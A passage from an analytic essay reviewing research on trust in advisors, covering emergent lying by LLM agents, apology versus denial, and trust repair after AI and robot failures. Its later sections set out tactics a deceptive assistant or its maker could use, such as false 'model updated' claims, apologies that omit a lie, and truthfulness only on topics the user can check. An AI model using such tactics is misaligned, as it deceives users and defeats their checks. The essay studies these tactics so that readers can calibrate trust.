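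An advisor's lies may also be harder to detect when people already trust it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested language-model agents on customers who began with low or high trust. Across 11 models whose agents lied without being told to, high initial trust raised the success rate of lies from about 18 to 58 per cent and lowered the detection rate from 72 to 32 per cent. When the researchers instructed the agents to lie, the success rate rose from 5 to 43 per cent and detection fell from 95 to 57. Trust had little effect on how often the agents lied, but customers who began with more trust also lost more of it. Their initial trust did not come from experience with the agent, so the result shows the effect of a good reputation and not how one forms.

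However, people do not simply believe a consistent advisor. In *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026), an advisor drew coloured balls from a hidden pot and recommended that a guesser call the pot blue or red. The pot stayed the same throughout a game, so the advisor's evidence accumulated. Some advisors were unbiased, while others earned money whenever the guesser chose a particular colour, which was equally likely to be blue or red. When guessers had no evidence of their own, their best policy was to always follow the advice, because the biases towards blue and red cancelled out on average and the unbiased advisors had some evidence about the pot.

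Guessers followed the advice only about 75 per cent of the time. They followed it less when the advisor changed its recommendation, which may have looked like ignorance, and when it repeated the same one many times, which may have looked like bias. They followed an automated advisor more readily, and both reactions were weaker. This is the opposite of algorithm aversion, and it suggests that people might be less suspicious of a machine with a hidden interest than of a human with one.

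In some games, guessers could draw a ball themselves. Their draws were less informative than the advisor's but could not be biased, and helped them reject wrong recommendations. Even so, these guessers were not right more often overall, which suggests that they also rejected some good advice.

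## Whether people treat a lie differently from a mistake, and whether trust can be repaired

How much a person holds bad advice against an advisor depends partly on why she thinks the advisor gave it, and partly on what the advisor or its maker says next.

### Failures of competence and failures of integrity

Psychologists distinguish failures of competence, in which an advisor lacks the knowledge or skill to do better, from failures of integrity, in which it breaks principles the other person expects it to follow. In the opening example, the assistant's 21 errors are failures of competence and its nine lies are failures of integrity, although the lack of integrity is mostly the company's.

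People judge a lie differently from a mistake. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) draws on a theory that the psychologists Reeder and Brewer published in 1979. People take one success as good evidence of skill and excuse a failure, because only a skilled person can do something difficult but anyone can have a bad day. With honesty, they give more weight to the failure, because dishonest people also tell the truth when it suits them. The paper's examples are a batter who hits one home run and is still considered a home-run hitter after striking out, and an employee who embezzles once and is considered an embezzler for years.

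A calculation shows when this makes sense. Suppose the woman thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that her assistant is honest but wrong on 7 per cent of questions, and a 20 per cent chance that it makes as many mistakes and also lies on another 3 per cent. If she finds one bad recommendation and can't tell the cause, the chance that the assistant is honest falls only to 74 per cent. If she learns that it was a lie, the chance falls to zero.

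However, her estimate of how often it gives good advice falls only from 92.4 to 90 per cent after she discovers the lie, so she would still do well to follow most of its recommendations.

### Apology and denial

Kim and colleagues tested how people respond when an accused person apologises or denies the accusation. They asked 200 business students to play a manager hiring a tax accountant and watch a recorded interview. The recruiter mentioned a rumour that the candidate had once understated a client's capital gains on a tax return. In one version, the candidate was said to have not known the rules well enough, and in the other, to have done it on purpose. The candidate then either admitted it, apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

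Seventy-one other students rated the candidate before and right after the accusation, without hearing her reply. Their ratings give a rough idea of how much trust she had to win back. All ratings run from 1 to 7.

| | Accused of ignorance | Accused of doing it on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Her integrity, before the accusation | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Her integrity, after the accusation | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Her integrity, after an apology | 5.3 | 2.7 |
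| Her integrity, after a denial | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Willingness to hire, before the accusation | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Willingness to hire, after the accusation | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Willingness to hire, after an apology | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Willingness to hire, after a denial | 4.2 | 4.5 |

An apology worked better than a denial when the candidate was accused of ignorance. A denial worked better when the accusation was dishonesty, because apologising confirms the dishonesty, which people find hardest to forgive. After an accusation of deliberate misreporting, an apology restored about a fifth of the lost belief in the candidate's integrity, while a denial restored about three-quarters.

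The students could not know whether a denial was true. In a second experiment, 444 students learned from a state accountancy board letter whether the candidate was guilty. When the board found her guilty of deliberate misreporting, students rated her integrity at 2.6 if she had apologised and 2.7 if she had falsely denied it. Kim and colleagues worry that people barely penalise such lies, which would give guilty people a reason to deny everything. But the students' willingness to hire her was 4.1 after an apology and only 2.8 after a false denial. Willingness to hire is closer to reliance than an integrity rating is, so the lie harmed her more than the integrity ratings suggest.

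Companies, like job candidates, face the temptation to deny wrongdoing. Fuoli et al. note in *Denial outperforms apology* that in earlier experiments, denial consistently worked better than apology when someone was accused of abusing trust for personal gain. A company accused of slanting its assistant towards a partner's products would be in that position, and few of its customers could prove the accusation.

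### A money game with and without lies

The hiring experiments measured reactions to a stranger's past. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) followed people who were let down themselves, over seven rounds with the same partner. In each round, the participant could keep $6 or pass it to the partner, which tripled it to $18. The partner then decided how much to return.

The partner was fictitious, and the researchers had it return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every round after that. Half of the 262 participants also received handwritten notes before the first two rounds, each promising to return $12. All participants therefore experienced the same selfish behaviour, but only half were also lied to. Before the third round, participants received an apology, a promise to return $9 every time, both, or neither.

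The researchers fitted a statistical model to the choices to estimate how much each message changed the chance that a participant would pass the money. The table gives these estimates in percentage points.

| | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Long run (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies, compared with selfishness alone | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |
| Promise, when there had been no lies | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
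| Promise, after lies | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 | +8 |
| Apology, when there had been no lies | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 | +2 |

Immediately after the two selfish rounds, participants who had heard lies and received no further message were no less willing to pass the money than those who had heard no lies. As the partner began to behave well, willingness recovered steadily among participants who had experienced only selfishness, but much more slowly among those who had also heard lies.

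A promise greatly sped up the recovery of trust after selfishness, but helped very little after lies. An apology made no detectable difference in either case. In the long run, honest behaviour restored trust after selfishness as fully without a promise as with one.

The lies also worked when they were told. In the second round, participants had already seen the partner break its first promise, and the second note said "I'll really return $12 this time." They were still 35 percentage points more likely to pass the money than people who had received no note. Over the two rounds, the liar earned considerably more than a partner who was selfish but didn't lie, then lost roughly as much over the next four as people stopped passing. Vigilance is supposed to deter lying in this way, but here every lie came to light within minutes. If a user caught only a third of an assistant's lies, and never learned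 that they were deliberate, the assistant would keep most of the gain and lose little afterward.

Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust never fully recovers from deception, which is a little stronger than their evidence supports. Their long-run figure is a projection from four honest rounds, and trust was still rising. People who had heard lies also passed more money in the early rounds and so had more of it taken, so some of the lasting damage may come from the loss rather than the lie. However, participants saw what the partner would have returned even when they kept their money, which helps trust recover. A person who stops consulting an advisor doesn't get that feedback.

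The two lies also came at the start, from a stranger with no track record. An assistant that has given good advice for a year has more trust to lose, but its record may also help it keep or regain some.

### When a machine lies

People may not judge machines in the same way, since many doubt that a machine can have intentions. In *I Don't Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) had a robot break a promise to each of 82 participants during a competitive game. The robot then framed the failure as one of either competence or integrity, and either apologised or denied it. Participants were more likely to retaliate in the game when the robot had framed the failure as one of integrity and then denied it. The same combination worked best for the job candidate in Kim and colleagues' study, but the students in that study had heard about the failure as a rumour, while these participants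 had experienced it.

*Lying About Lying* (2023), by Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard, comes closest to the case of an advisor that lies. More than 300 participants, most of the total, drove a dying friend to a hospital in an online simulation. A robot assistant warned that its sensors had detected police ahead and advised them to stay under the speed limit. On arrival, the participants learned that there had been no police. The robot then gave one of several replies, only some of which admitted the deception.

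No reply from the robot restored trust completely. A plain "I'm sorry" with no admission of lying restored the most. Among the replies that admitted the lie, an explanation of why the robot had lied worked best. The researchers suggest that people assume false information from a robot is a malfunction rather than a lie, and that an apology that leaves out the lie lets them go on thinking so.

People rarely distinguish a lie from a mistake unless they are told. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, suspicion of error and suspicion of deception rose and fell together.

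In a study by Smith and colleagues, people who saw warning flags about a chatbot's manipulation during the conversation trusted its intentions less and said they would rely less on its advice. Their belief in its good intentions fell by more than four-fifths of a standard deviation, while their intended reliance fell by about half a standard deviation. Some evidently thought that a chatbot with bad motives could still give usable advice.

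Everyone in that experiment learned at the end what the chatbot had been instructed to do. Those who had seen the flags still rated its advice a third to a half of a standard deviation lower than those who had only just found out. Telling people afterwards therefore undid less of the chatbot's influence than warning them at the moment of the lie. If the woman learns in December from a news story that her assistant favoured a partner, she may think worse of the company but keep the opinions about supplements she formed in March.

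Telling people only that a machine might deceive them lowers their trust less selectively. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) examined the external displays that automated vehicles use to signal to people nearby. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 10 after each encounter. Those who knew deception was possible gave lower ratings than those who did not, whether or not the display had deceived them, and they were no better at noticing deception.

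### Repair after an AI's mistakes

Far more studies concern honest mistakes than lies. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, had 300 people judge whether a simulated AI had named pictures correctly. Half saw shapes and half saw animals. Each set included familiar pictures, such as a rectangle or a cat, and pictures so obscure that almost nobody could check the AI's answer. The AI was right on 80 per cent of the first ten pictures, 20 per cent of the next ten and 80 per cent of the last ten.

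Trust fell by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale during the bad phase. Before the last phase, the AI gave most participants a message in which it apologised, denied that anything had gone wrong, promised to do better or announced that its model had been updated. The rest saw no message. The table compares final trust among participants who saw each message with final trust among those who saw none, after adjusting for earlier trust.

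| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

Better accuracy alone restored some of the trust, but not all of it. Announcing a new model raised trust above its starting level, and was the only message that did significantly better than saying nothing. The apology did better than the denial, but its advantage over saying nothing was small enough to be chance. The denial made some people think the AI was deceiving them, because they had seen it get easy pictures wrong.

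The most effective message, an announcement that the model had been updated, was untrue. The researchers had scripted every answer in advance, and the AI was exactly as accurate in the last phase as in the first. Yet people who read the announcement ended up trusting the AI more than they had at the start. One said the announcement had left them "no longer as suspicious of it intentionally providing incorrect answers."

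Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, studied a single failure. They had 294 South Korean adults with experience of investment funds receive recommendations from an AI advisor over three rounds. In the second round, some participants learned that the recommended fund had lost money. Some of these then read an explanation that attributed the loss to a slump in biotechnology, global interest rates and too little diversification, and included advice on managing the risk in future.

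One bad result lowered trust substantially. The explanation restored it, and there was some evidence that trust ended higher than it had begun. People who knew more about finance reacted more strongly to both the bad result and the explanation.

This seems at odds with the betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, in which one confident error had no detectable effect on bets and a run of errors lowered them for a long time. But one failure in two rounds is a much worse record than one in 60. In the Beta model, a failure after one success lowers trust from 82 to 75 per cent, while a failure after 50 successes lowers it by less than two points.

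A fund can also lose money after good advice, and market conditions are then a reasonable explanation, but an advisor on commission would give the same one. Han and Ko chose explanations as the remedy because they regard an algorithm's errors as failures of competence, and participants could not have told from their experience if that assumption was wrong.

In the third study, *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made a false health claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, a web page, an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or Drew itself corrected the claim.

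All three corrections changed people's minds about equally. Those who heard the correction from Drew rated it 5.6 out of 7 for trustworthiness, while the other two groups rated it 4.8. The study shows that self-correction did less damage than correction by others, but it can't show how much trust returned, because nobody rated Drew before the false claim or after a conversation without one. Some people in the self-correction group still trusted Drew less than before.

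Many people took self-correction as a sign of honesty. When the correction came from another source, a few reinterpreted the earlier conversation. One decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie". Drew's false claim was the same in every group, so the source of the correction influenced whether people saw the claim as a mistake or a lie.

### How far reliance comes back

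These three studies measured repair mostly through self-reports. Pareek and colleagues recorded whether participants agreed with the AI on each picture, but reported the effect of the messages only on trust ratings. Han and Ko asked about intentions to keep using the advisor. Sen and Lee measured trust and belief in the false claim, but did not give people another recommendation to follow or reject. The studies therefore don't show whether people rely on the advisor again when their trust recovers.

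The money game is the exception, because trust ratings and decisions moved together there. Only 24 of the 262 participants ever gave a higher trust rating in a round when they kept the money than in one when they passed it. But that decision depended only on whether they trusted their partner, whereas people sometimes follow an advisor they distrust.

Research on robots suggests that attempts to repair trust work less well after repeated failures. In experiments described in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), after a robot had failed three times, no apology, explanation, promise or denial fully restored people's belief in its ability or its integrity, and denial was consistently the worst. *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out that the failures may have come too quickly for trust to recover in between. An advisor that lies three times in a hundred would leave plenty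 of time for that recovery. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025), an account of a review of 22 such studies, reports that apologies often fail.

Timing may affect what people do as well as what they say. *When Robots Say No* cites a simulated emergency in which fewer people followed a robot out of a building when it tried to repair their trust after its failure than when it tried during the failure. Early disclosure also had more effect than late disclosure in the result with the warning flags, but there it lowered trust.

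### Restoring trust in an advisor that will deceive again

All of these techniques work by changing what the user believes about the advisor, so they can succeed even if the advisor itself hasn't changed. In most of the experiments this is harmless, because the researchers made the advisor behave well afterwards. But an assistant with a standing instruction to favour a partner's products would go on lying after the apology.

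The company behind the assistant could also choose, to some extent, which kind of failure to admit. If the woman complains about the supplement, the company can reply that the assistant was working from old information and that the company has now updated the model. Three findings would be useful to a dishonest company. Kim and colleagues found that people judged the same incorrect tax return quite differently depending on whether they put it down to ignorance or intent, and that after an apology they rated the candidate a full point more employable in the first case. The robot that left its lie out of its apology did better than the one that confessed. Announcing an update reduced suspicions of deliberate deception even though there had been no update.

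Self-correction carries a similar risk. People who had told Drew more about themselves changed their minds more when Drew corrected itself, but this link did not appear when the correction came from a web page or Dr. Kerry. The researchers recommend building rapport so that users will take corrections seriously, but rapport may also lead users to take a chatbot's deceptive explanations seriously. An advisor could also admit small errors to gain trust before telling a large lie, much as the malevolent senders in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment told the truth until the important period.

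Trust may still be worth restoring after a lie. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the aim is appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance. Distrust loses people money if the advisor has reformed. In projections from the money game, people who had heard lies would go on earning about $7.60 a round, compared with $8.70 for those who had met only selfishness, because the people who had heard lies kept refusing a partner that now returned $9 every time. The same caution would have saved them money if the partner had gone back to returning nothing, and they had no way of knowing whether it had reformed.

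### Whether performance and evidence are better grounds

The natural reply is that people should ignore apologies and judge the advisor by what it does next and by evidence they can check. The money game partly supports this, since good behaviour produced all of the lasting recovery in trust and the promise only made it faster. How well this approach works against rare lies depends on how strongly a run of good advice shows that the advisor is honest.

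Suppose the company says it has removed the instruction to favour its partner, and the woman gives this an even chance of being true. If it is false, she will still notice about one lie in every 100 recommendations. After 100 recommendations in which she notices no lie, the chance that the company told the truth rises only to 73 per cent. It takes 300, a full year of use, to reach 95 per cent. If she checked every recommendation thoroughly, she would reach 95 per cent after about 100.

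She can do much better by checking the questions on which the company has a motive to lie. Suppose, as before, that one question in 20 concerns a partner's product and that an unreformed assistant misleads her on 60 per cent of those. Five honest answers in a row on such questions raise the chance that it has reformed to 99 per cent, and she learns more from those five checks than from 100 spread over all questions. She need not wait for such questions to come up, because she can ask some whose answers she has already found.

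People don't naturally check this way. In the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, participants judged the AI on obscure pictures by how it had just done on a familiar one. A correct answer on the familiar picture raised the odds that they would accept the next answer by about 60 per cent. This approach is sensible if the AI is equally good at both kinds of picture, but the researchers warn that it leads to misplaced trust if the AI is not. Participants' judgements of the obscure pictures were right only half the time. An assistant that told the truth about subjects its user knows and lied about those she doesn't would pass this test indefinitely.

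Even the targeted checks assume that the company has not moved its favours to another partner whose products she hasn't thought to test.

Checkable evidence can still mislead. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* notes that an advisor can change someone's decision by choosing which true facts to disclose. The flight-booking assistants that Wu and colleagues tested seldom lied but often did not mention a sponsorship. The woman could confirm every claim her assistant made about the expensive supplement, but she would not learn that the cheaper one, which the assistant left out, has the same ingredients unless she looked it up too.
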